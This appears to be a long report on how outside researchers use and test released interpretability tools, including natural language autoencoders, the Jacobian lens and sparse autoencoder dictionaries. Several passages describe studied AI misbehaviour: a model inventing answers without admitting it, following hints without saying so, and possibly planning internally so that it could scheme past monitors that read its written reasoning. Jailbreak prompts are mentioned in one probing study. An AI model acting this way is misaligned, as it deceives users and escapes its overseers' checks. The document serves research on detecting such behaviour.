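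Outsiders have trained smaller verbalizer-reconstructor pairs, including one that Andy Xu made for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lin and Chanin found it surprisingly workable for simple concepts but couldn't reproduce the poetry-planning result with it. Neuronpedia's team also found an unplanned use for the Gemma verbalizer. When they gave it the direction of a sparse autoencoder latent instead of an activation, it sometimes wrote a reasonable label. The reverse test, which used the reconstructor to turn an existing label into a vector, almost always scored badly.

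Neuronpedia asked contributors for NLA benchmarks that are hard to game, and researchers have begun to build tests with known answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses Qwen models that keep a secret word, and others into which the researchers inject one of 58 concepts. In another test, Qwen has to look up a fact with a broken tool. The researchers select the cases in which Qwen invents an answer without admitting it, then check whether the NLA's explanation suggests that Qwen knows the answer is invented. Some explanations do, with phrases such as "mock license records". But the scores vary so much between training runs with different random seeds that the researchers don't use this test to compare versions of the method. An outsider who has downloaded only one NLA pair therefore has reason to be cautious about treating its explanations as evidence of dishonesty.

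*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also evaluates explanations claim by claim, because a good overall reconstruction can hide individual errors. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly to these later papers, but it had already acknowledged in its own paper that the objective doesn't guarantee faithful explanations.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) presents it as a refinement of an older method, the logit lens. The logit lens takes W_U, the fixed matrix that converts a transformer's final vector into token scores, and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This often works near the end of a model, but earlier layers may represent the same concept in a different direction.

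Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the output matrix uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "eight". A middle layer stores "spider" in the second number, so h = (0, 1). The logit lens would decode this as "eight". If the later layers usually swap the two numbers, a correction matrix that also swaps them turns h into (1, 0), which correctly gives "spider".

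To find the correction matrix for a real model, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the vector at layer ℓ would change the final vectors at the same token and all later ones. These derivatives form a Jacobian matrix. They average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E [∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, gives the logit lens. Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to one text. Including later tokens lets the lens pick up words the model may produce eventually but isn't about to produce.

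Another method, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix to each layer, but trains it to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and show the final answer.

### Changing "spider" to "ant"

Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swap "spider" for "ant" by measuring how much of each word's lens direction the activation contains and exchanging the two amounts. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 and 3, and everything outside those two directions stays the same. This changes Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

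On 50 questions of this kind, swapping in a random concept from the same category produced the matching new answer 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the swap changes the answer directly, which could happen if the "spider" direction already contains a little of "8". They compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that Claude works out the animal first and the number of legs afterwards.

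The researchers define the "J-space" as all the sums of a few lens directions, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of activations never accounted for more than 10% of their variation, but it had a large effect on reasoning. In a test on 90 questions, they found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they swapped the remainder while keeping the concept's J-space part fixed, the success rate fell to 6%.

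Other tasks don't seem to depend on the J-space. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts when researchers blocked its J-space, but it lost its higher-order abilities.

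The paper compares this with global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain makes a small amount of information available for speech and deliberate reasoning while most processing stays unconscious. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to remove the single-token limit by computing a direction for each candidate phrase and comparing that direction with the activation.

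### Outside tests of the Jacobian lens

Anthropic released its code for the lens under the Apache 2.0 licence. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page offers ready-made lenses produced with that code, and other people have also used the code. *jspace lenses* offers lenses for five open models, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers standard and modified versions for eight. On 15 October 2026, Neuronpedia announced the J++ Lens, which it describes as a better Jacobian lens.

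The most thorough replication is by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, and two researchers he was supervising, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. Anthropic invited Nanda to review the paper and sent him an advance draft. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, he reports that they reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. He found the evidence from multi-step reasoning convincing. But on some of the Qwen prompts he checked, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so for those prompts the comparison doesn't rule out that swapping the concept acts on the answer directly.

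Nanda's group used only 25 prompts to fit the lens. The number of backward passes grows with the number of prompts times the width of the residual stream, so a model with a width of 5,000 needs roughly 125,000 passes for 25 prompts and 5 million for 1,000. Anthropic's comparisons suggest that even ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000. Nanda's group also fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model with four prompts in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, but did not check it carefully.

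The replication also produced a new finding. On ambiguous sentences, the Qwen lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Steering against these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. Nanda calls the result preliminary because steering can also damage a model in other ways.

He considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and expects false positives. He is also cautious about the experiments in which Anthropic suppressed words such as "fake" and Claude then behaved worse in a safety test. Suppressing a word also makes Claude less likely to write it, and writing that a scenario is fake may affect what Claude does next.

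A commenter on the review tested for the expected false positives, using a plan registered in advance. They applied the released lens for Qwen2.5-7B to a model that sometimes follows a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, and a method based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin set in advance. On control texts with no hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, which the commenter treats as chance. The lens therefore raised few false alarms in this test, but it wasn't clearly better than counting words in the transcript.

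The results on smaller models are mixed. *JLence* reimplements the method from its description alone and runs on a Mac with Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens*, reports a failed replication on GPT-2. On 60 prompts, the logit lens recovered the model's own next token better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested. In early layers, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands. This is a weakness for predicting the next word, but it doesn't directly test Anthropic's main claim, which concerns unspoken intermediate concepts in much larger models.

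The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, questioned the comparison with the brain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They pointed out that information enters the human workspace in an all-or-nothing way, which Anthropic's draft hadn't shown for Claude. They also thought 25 active concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. Anthropic responded with new analyses showing that Claude's later layers switched quickly to one interpretation when the evidence was ambiguous, and that the 25 or so tokens formed only about six coherent ideas. The neuroscientists accepted these results as signs of limited capacity but said it was still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

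### The Assistant Axis and HeadVis

The Assistant Axis is a direction in a model's activations that separates its usual assistant character from the other characters it can play. The software corrects any activation h that scores too low along this direction. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest acceptable score, the corrected activation is h′ = h + max(0, τ − v·h) v. With τ = 2, an activation that scores 0.5 gets an extra 1.5v, while one that scores 3 stays the same. Outsiders can look for such a direction in an open-weight model by comparing its average activations as an assistant and in other roles, which takes far less compute than training an NLA. Outsiders don't yet seem to have published tests of the released axis.

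HeadVis, the browser for attention heads, covers more than 36,000 heads. It shows measurements for each head and examples of text on which it is active. Since July 2026, visitors have also been able to enter their own text, which lets them look for an induction head (the kind that copies "Sally" in the earlier example). The July update also corrected the layer numbers for some Qwen models, in which only every fourth layer has full attention, so layer numbers that users recorded for those models before then may be wrong. HeadVis, too, seems to have had no independent published evaluation, but users can check what it shows for a particular head by running the open model themselves.

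## Who uses the tools, and what alignment research has come of it?

Thousands of people have looked at the released tools, but far fewer have published research that depends on them. Most of that research improves interpretability methods or studies how models handle ordinary tasks. Studies of deception, hidden goals and similar alignment problems are rarer, and one of the most detailed is by an Anthropic fellow and an Anthropic employee.

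### Signs of use

Visitors to GitHub, where developers publish most of the code, can bookmark a project with a star. Hugging Face, which hosts the trained dictionaries, has a similar "like" button. The table combines counts of stars and likes with figures from Neuronpedia's newsletters and from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

| Date | Tool | Figure | What the figure can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
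| 13 June 2025 | Attribution graphs on Neuronpedia | Almost 5,000 generated | How many people made them, or why |
| June 2025 | Neuronpedia's programming interface | Record of 100,000 calls in a day | How many calls came from the same script |
| Mid-2025 | circuit-tracer | 2,210 stars | Whether the people who starred it ran it |
| Mid-2025 | Transformer Debugger | About 4,000 stars | Whether anyone still used it |
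| September 2025 | Gemma Scope (residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B) | 14 likes | Use by people who never clicked the button |
| March 2026 | Gemma Scope 2 | 70 likes | The same |
| 14 April 2026 | Neuronpedia's own code | 794 stars and 98 forks (personal copies) | Visits to the website |

Lin reported the 5,000 graphs 15 days after circuit-tracer came out, so visitors were making more than 300 a day on average. Neuronpedia had given a few researchers higher limits on automated calls. One script can make thousands of calls, so a handful of projects could account for much of the activity on the record day.

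GitHub stars overstate serious use. The library by Hanna and colleagues collected its 2,210 stars in about two months, while *Sparse Coding*, part of Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research in 2025, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time people worked in this area. Tools also keep their stars after developers stop maintaining them, as with Transformer Debugger.

The number of likes probably understates how much people use these tools. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* page, which has 14 likes, holds only one part of the first Gemma Scope, and people can study the same dictionaries on Neuronpedia without visiting it. They can also study the second release there without visiting the page where Google DeepMind published it.

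Citations have a different problem, because a paper can cite a method without using anything the developer released. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) applies Anthropic's type of transcoder, with the same kind of sparsity penalty, to models that process images. No developer had released transcoders for those models, so the researchers, most of them at Rutgers University, trained their own. A citation count would not distinguish this paper from one that used circuit-tracer on Gemma.

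Other signs of academic use are less direct. In November 2025, Neuronpedia added a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B "by popular demand", in time for authors answering reviewers at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Researchers were evidently using the site for papers under review, although that dictionary came from Goodfire, not from a frontier developer.

The tools have also become teaching material. Google DeepMind said ARENA, a training course for people entering technical AI safety, would replace the original Gemma Scope with Gemma Scope 2 in its exercises. One ARENA learner, Zach Goldfine, has built software that helps AI coding agents replicate interpretability papers. According to Lin and colleagues, he used it to produce a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, on six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A course can influence research for years because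 new researchers tend to start with the models and methods they learned on, but nobody seems to have published figures on how many ARENA students go on to use the dictionaries in research.

None of these counts include the indirect effect of an earlier OpenAI release, which provided data and code for building Neuronpedia. According to Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, the site began in summer 2023 as a reference for GPT-2's neurons. It was first a game in which players wrote explanations for neurons. They contributed more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The site dropped the game in early 2024 to focus on serving researchers, and it now hosts tools from all three developers.

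### What the research is about

Shallow Review's page lists 43 works from 2025, and it gives the field's purpose as identifying "deception and other misbehaviors". A rough sort by title suggests that most of the work is still some way from that purpose:

| Subject, judging by the title | Works |
|---|---|
| Developing, testing or criticising the methods | 26 |
| Images and multimodal models | 6 |
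| How language models reason, learn from context, handle grammar or change with chat training | 6 |
| Hallucination, unlearning, safety trade-offs or human feedback | 5 |

No title in the list mentions deception, evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) or hidden goals. However, a methods paper may use deception as its test case without mentioning it in the title. Shallow Review also sorts research by approach, so a deception study that used a dictionary as one tool among several might appear on another page. The list doesn't separate work that used released dictionaries from work that used dictionaries trained for the study, so it is a better guide to the field than to who uses the released tools.

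The nine projects below, all from 2025 or 2026, come from two of Neuronpedia's newsletters and from papers and code that credit circuit tracing. This selection favours people in contact with Neuronpedia, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

Five of the nine try to improve the tools or make them easier to use. Giuseppe Birardi wrote software to group latents in circuit tracing, which had been done by hand. It tests latents with additional prompts and groups those that respond to the same concept. On prompts about US state capitals, its groups were easier to interpret than groups made by geometric clustering. The simplified graphs had a replacement score of about 0.54, so they traced slightly more than half of the influence on the output back to the prompt.

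Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences, borrowed a technique from systems biology. His program searches attribution graphs for "network motifs", which are small, recurring patterns of connections. Melissa Wessel made a page that shows two latents side by side, such as one from the base version of Gemma 3 4B and one from the chat version. OpenMOSS contributed the attention extension described earlier.

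Transluce, an AI research organisation, wrote its own circuit-tracing library for Llama and Qwen models. It traces the models' own MLP neurons, so users don't need transcoders. The library also groups the neurons and describes each group. Transluce reused the interactive graph viewer from circuit-tracer, so the release saved it some interface work but didn't supply the main method.

Two of the remaining projects are outside alignment. The image study by Chatzoudis and colleagues found that 4 of a model's 12 layers contributed enough to its final representation to recover the original accuracy. The other project, *GraphGhost*, shared by the GitHub user DDigimon, adapts circuit-tracer to models that users train themselves. Its code accompanies two papers on how transformers solve problems about graphs (networks of connected points).

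That leaves two projects on alignment questions, one about hidden planning and one about harmful personas.

### Do open models plan ahead?

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ask whether language models plan what they will say without writing the plan down. This matters for safety because many proposals for monitoring AI systems depend on reading the systems' written reasoning. If a model can plan internally, it might scheme without alerting the monitor.

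Earlier studies had looked for planning with probes. If a probe could predict a later word from a model's current activations, some researchers took this as evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen consider that too weak. A model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has very predictable future tokens, but it doesn't need to plan. They say that a model is planning after n tokens only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept t that meets two conditions:

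1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce t at position n + k, where k > 1.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that make t fit.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas", and this may later cause it to output "Austin". That meets the first condition. But the model would output "is" whatever the capital was, so the second condition probably fails.

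The main experiment uses the choice between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should continue with "an accountant". Choosing "an" requires some information about the next word. Two similar tasks test whether the model writes "there is" before "1", and whether it chooses the right Spanish article.

The researchers tested five Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five correctly predicted "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did equally well on "an". The two smallest always predicted "a", and the other two fell in between. In the counting task, models below 14 billion parameters could correctly calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog", so their mistakes didn't always come from not having the answer.

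Hanna and Ameisen then used circuit-tracer to draw attribution graphs. In the 14B model, latents for "accountant" activated others that promote "an". To find such planning latents automatically, they looked for latents that were active on the last token of the prompt and either raised the score of the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most.

They tested these planning latents by setting them to zero where a model had answered correctly and multiplying them by five where it had answered wrongly. On "an" examples, zeroing the latents made the correct article less likely, and amplifying them made it much more likely. On "a" examples, neither change had much effect, perhaps because a model that already favours "a" doesn't need a plan to choose it. Amplifying random latents didn't help, although zeroing them sometimes did harm.

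The planned word seems to influence the article largely through intermediate latents that promote "a" or "an". The "accountant" latent could instead have promoted the token "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers amplified the planning latents again while holding all the model's other latents at their original values, which blocks indirect effects. The benefit mostly disappeared, and amplification now lowered the chance of the right article as often as it raised it.

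Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case choosing "an" just begins that word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where the words are much less likely to form a single unit. The Spanish task was less successful. The latents they found responded to the English word for the answer, which has no grammatical gender and so doesn't determine the article.

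The researchers tested longer-range planning with rhyming couplets, where Anthropic had found its best example of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters write couplets on 43 topics, then gave each model the 985 first lines and had it complete the couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, and their graphs contained latents that track when a line is about to end and what sound it needs. But even these models seldom chose the earlier words of the line to lead up to the rhyme. When the researchers steered models towards a chosen word in ordinary prose, they saw some planning of both kinds, and it increased with model size.

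The "an" result is good causal evidence, but for a very modest kind of planning. The planned word comes only one word after the choice it affects, whereas a hidden scheme would take many steps. The couplet result is harder to interpret. Haiku may be more capable than Qwen3, but the transcoders could also have missed planning that doesn't correspond to any of their latents. The trend with model size is more important for safety, because if planning keeps increasing with scale, studies of small models will underestimate how much larger models plan.

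The public release wasn't essential for this study, because Hanna helped build circuit-tracer and its Qwen3 transcoders. He is at the University of Amsterdam but did the work as an Anthropic fellow, and Ameisen works for Anthropic. The release is more useful to anyone who wants to check the results, because the Qwen3 models, the transcoders, the library and the study's code are all public, although outsiders still can't check the comparison with Haiku.

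### Harmful personas and hidden hints

The other alignment project, by Andy Arditi and a colleague named Chen, is less closely connected to the developers. They looked for latents associated with a "misaligned persona", a harmful character that a model can adopt. Neuronpedia describes the work as reproducing an earlier finding in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The project covers seven layers of each model, and visitors to Neuronpedia can steer Llama with the latents to see how its answers change.

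Neuronpedia credits the dictionaries to Arditi, and none came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The study therefore didn't need the developers' dictionaries, although a shared website made the result easier to inspect. A page of latents and steering examples doesn't show how reliably the latents would detect a harmful persona in new conversations.

A third case, on the faithfulness of stated reasoning, did use a released tool. It was an outside test of the Jacobian lens on a model that sometimes follows hints without saying so. Of the three cases, the clearest positive result came from people connected to Anthropic, the independent project trained its own dictionaries, and the Jacobian lens test was inconclusive.

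### Who counts as an outsider?

Company researchers in this field often work with people outside, as they did on the planning study. Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda co-wrote 12 of the 43 works on Shallow Review's list, and many of his co-authors don't work for the company. He also supervises newcomers through MATS, a research fellowship, and Lin notes that many of his past fellows had no research experience.

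A supervised research fellow who has no access to Gemini's internals and depends entirely on public models and dictionaries is an outsider in terms of access. But the fellow also gets advice from someone who knows the tools' weaknesses, and perhaps help in choosing a question suited to the tools. If such projects succeed more often than those of isolated researchers, the supervision may explain the difference as much as the release does. Counting every paper with a university affiliation as independent would therefore exaggerate how much the tools help researchers without such supervision.

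Most of the releases on Neuronpedia come from outside the three developers. In October 2026, the site listed 35 releases, of which 10 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Anthropic's fellows. The other 25 came from universities, companies such as Alibaba and Goodfire, and individuals, including five from David Chanin, who develops SAELens. However, this count treats a dictionary for one layer as equal to Gemma Scope 2, which has more than 64 million latents on the site, according to Chanin and colleagues. By size, Google DeepMind still provides much of what outsiders can browse.

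### Dependence on a few models

In June 2025, Gemma 2 2B was the only model on which Neuronpedia's visitors could trace a new prompt. It was practical because the model and its transcoders run on a graphics card with about 15 gigabytes of memory. Neuronpedia had data for 11 models in March 2025, and by October 2026 it listed 40, counting base and chat versions separately. Three-quarters of the 40 are Gemma models (18) or Qwen models (12).

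Popular models also get further improvements, which make them even more convenient. In November 2025, Neuronpedia used a newer explanation method to rewrite many of its automatic labels for Gemma 2 dictionaries. It also let users switch between two sets of transcoders for the same prompt, but only on Gemma 2 2B. A researcher choosing a model that month would have found better labels and more ways to check a result on Gemma than on most alternatives.

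In the planning study's "a" or "an" task, the two Qwen3 models with fewer than 2 billion parameters never chose "an" and seldom had any planning latents active. Someone who studied only models of that size might have concluded that language models don't plan in this way. The available transcoders covered Qwen3 only up to 14 billion parameters, so Hanna and Ameisen could observe the 32B model's answers but couldn't trace them. For alignment, the lack of transcoders for larger models is the more serious problem, because the behaviours of greatest concern, such as sustained deception, are likely to be more developed in those models.

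Convenience also affects which prompts people use. The Dallas question appears in Anthropic's original paper, Hanna and colleagues' repeat on Gemma, Lin's steering demonstration and OpenMOSS's graph with attention. Birardi's tests also used state capitals. A method that works well on short factual questions may fail on long conversations or cases where the model has a reason to mislead someone.

Repeating work on the same models and examples makes results comparable. When OpenMOSS added attention to the Dallas graph, readers who knew the earlier version could see what the new nodes contributed. For the 2025 joint review, four teams split the comparison of 11 transcoder designs, which Lin thinks was faster than leaving it to one team. Such comparisons mean little if each group uses a different model, because a difference in results could come from the model or the method. Standard models are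 therefore most useful for testing tools. To learn whether a safety-relevant behaviour is general, researchers need to look for it in several model families and sizes, as Hanna and Ameisen did for size but not for family.

When research groups share software, one mistake can affect many of them, but more people also have a chance to find it. On 14 January 2026, Decode Research published a version of circuit-tracer that fixed a bug in graphs made with skip transcoders, the type Google DeepMind recommends for Gemma 3. The older code had ignored the skip connection when it calculated the error terms, which made them look too large. The bug could have affected any graph for Llama 3.2 1B or Gemma 3 made with those transcoders. Researchers who made such graphs with an earlier version need to rerun them before relying on the error terms.

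## Did the released dictionaries pass independent tests?

The released dictionaries mostly failed independent tests, at least on tasks where the researcher already knows what to look for. In early 2025, three groups tested the first Gemma Scope on detecting or steering known concepts, and simpler methods did better in all three studies. Earlier evaluations had mainly measured how accurately a dictionary rebuilds activations and how easy its latents are to explain, but a dictionary can do well on both without letting anyone do something new.

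### Probing for known concepts

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on latents with probes trained on raw activations across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page. The study used Google DeepMind's released dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, then repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, a public set from another research group.

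For each task, they took the activation at the last token of a text and encoded it with the dictionary. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activation, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

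The researchers found that a practitioner who tried every available method on validation data and kept the best would have picked a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks when balanced data was plentiful, and that the average test score would have dropped slightly. They expected dictionaries to help more in difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, or flipped up to half the labels. None of these changes gave the dictionaries a meaningful average advantage.

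Latent-based probes also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French translations of them, because it mainly tracked the English phrase rather than the concept and wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

Anthropic had earlier reported that dictionaries had a slight advantage on one dataset when it used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, and the share on which latents beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline still used only the last token. When they let the baseline combine information from all the tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

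Two of the paper's five authors had helped make Gemma Scope, so the test wasn't fully independent, though they had little reason to want a negative result. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team adds that reconstruction error, which developers had spent much of the previous year reducing, may be a poor guide to usefulness.

### Steering with known concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concept detection and steering on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using Google DeepMind's released dictionaries at two layers of each model. It took 500 concepts per layer from the descriptions of the dictionaries' latents. For each concept, a language model helped produce 144 labelled examples, half of which expressed the concept.

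In the steering test, another language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1, for example, give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score 0. A method therefore couldn't score well just by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" in every sentence.

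Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means, which subtracts one average from another as in the refusal example, was among the best methods for detection and beat the dictionaries at both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues estimated that each training example cost less than $0.00006, so the training data for one concept cost less than a cent.

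Wrong automatic descriptions could have put the dictionaries at a disadvantage in this comparison. When a description is wrong, the benchmark tests a latent on a concept it never tracked, while the other methods learn from examples of the right concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found one such mislabeled latent, which identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

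In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and describe latents. On AxBench, steering with these latents came close to the performance of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. This suggests that the dictionary contained useful steering directions that often couldn't be found from the original labels. But the same labelled data could also be used to compute a difference-in-means direction without a dictionary, so the result is only a weak reason to use one for steering.

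### Google DeepMind's own negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of the company's released dictionaries on a safety task, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and included copies of the dictionaries that they had trained further on chat data.

The training set contained harmful and harmless requests, including several jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The researchers also made harmless prompts that look harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contains. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training set.

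An ordinary linear probe on the whole activation generalised better than probes on a few well-chosen latents, with an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a probe on the whole activation might learn accidental patterns. The best single latents did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data well but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

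Part of the problem was that the Gemma Scope reconstructions lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on them instead of on the original activations, its AUC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. The drop on new prompts matters more because a safety monitor has to work on kinds of prompts it hasn't seen.

Smith and colleagues announced that they were deprioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders. They stressed that their own experiment wouldn't have been enough to justify this, and also cited Kantamneni and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, a failed attempt to make models forget dangerous knowledge, and work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than latents did. They speculated that the field was over-invested in sparse autoencoders.

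Nine months later, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2. The release was consistent with the team's earlier statement that dictionaries would stay in its toolkit. The March post had also recommended, proposed or praised the release's main remedies: further training on chat data, the penalty on overactive latents and the Matryoshka loss. But the three downstream tests all predate Gemma Scope 2, so they don't show whether these changes close the gap with simple probes.

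### Was harmful intent a fair test?

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that such experiments don't test the main claim about dictionaries. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not give probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. He thought the failure was stronger evidence of the limits of interpretability on this task than of a problem with sparse autoencoders in particular. The Google DeepMind side agreed that the choice of tasks could be better, but argued that such a large gap suggested the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts.

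Another commenter pointed out that the model may have its own concept that only resembles ours. For example, it might represent "requests that sound like trouble", which usually coincides with harmful intent as the dataset defines it. A latent that tracked the model's concept perfectly would then score worse than a probe trained on the dataset's labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it is about to refuse. That would be a better test for anyone who wants to understand the model's internal concepts, but someone who needs a filter for harmful prompts would still choose the linear probe.

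### Different training runs find different latents

If a dictionary reveals the concepts a model uses, a second training run should find roughly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained their own autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. Dictionaries with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, had only 30% of their latents in common across runs. TopK autoencoders varied more between runs than ReLU ones, even at the same sparsity.

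Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up activations and shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the model's features. Public dictionaries can hide this problem because two groups that download the same file will find the same latent and may take their agreement as confirmation, even though a dictionary from another training run might not contain that latent.

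### Many transcoder latents are copies of neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, including Google DeepMind's from Gemma Scope 2, and found that many of their latents closely match single neurons. Piotrowski helped build circuit-tracer and now works at Anthropic, and Shabalin was an Anthropic fellow, so the study is independent of Google DeepMind but not of Anthropic.

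The researchers counted a latent as a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads and writes both closely matched those of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Neuron features are rare in early layers. In the late layers of Gemma 3, they made up 5.9% of the dictionary for the 1B model and 37.1% for the 27B model. They are active much more often than other latents, so they accounted for 57.9% of all latent activity in the smaller model and 82.8% in the larger one.

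The other latents were less reliable. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the researchers trained their own pairs of transcoders from different random starts. In a dictionary of about a million latents, only 22,000 had a close match in the second run, and about half of those were neuron features. A dictionary a quarter as wide had 20,400 latents with a close match, so quadrupling the width added very few.

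Another test compared how a tiny change to the input affects the real MLP layer and Google DeepMind's transcoder for it. The cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.3, both with all the latents and with the neuron features alone. With only the remaining latents, it was about 0.05. The remaining latents improve the reconstruction but don't match how the layer responds to small changes.

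Transcoders did have some advantages over neurons. On two-word phrases, the chosen latent was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never were. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's transcoders also traced more of the influence on the output than neurons did. A researcher studying specific phrases or early layers therefore has good reason to use transcoders, but in the late layers of a large model, the model's own neurons already provide much of what a transcoder offers.

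### A model with known answers

None of these tests can show whether a latent is correct, because nobody knows the true features of Gemma or Llama. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) uses a small five-layer model that writes children's stories to get around this. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 can be active on a token. The neurons are fairly easy to interpret, so their output directions can serve as known features to check latents against.

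The researchers trained their own sparse autoencoder and transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active at a time. For every neuron, they found the latent whose output direction was most similar to the neuron's. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, where 1 would be a perfect recovery. The conditions were ideal for the autoencoder because every activation was a sum of 8 directions from a fixed list of the right length. The autoencoder reconstructed the activations with an error of only 3.8% but got most of the directions badly wrong.

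This result supports using transcoders rather than autoencoders to study MLP layers. The test didn't cover residual-stream dictionaries, which most people use for steering. It also used children's stories, which contain few of the abstract concepts that matter for safety.

### Are neurons readable after all?

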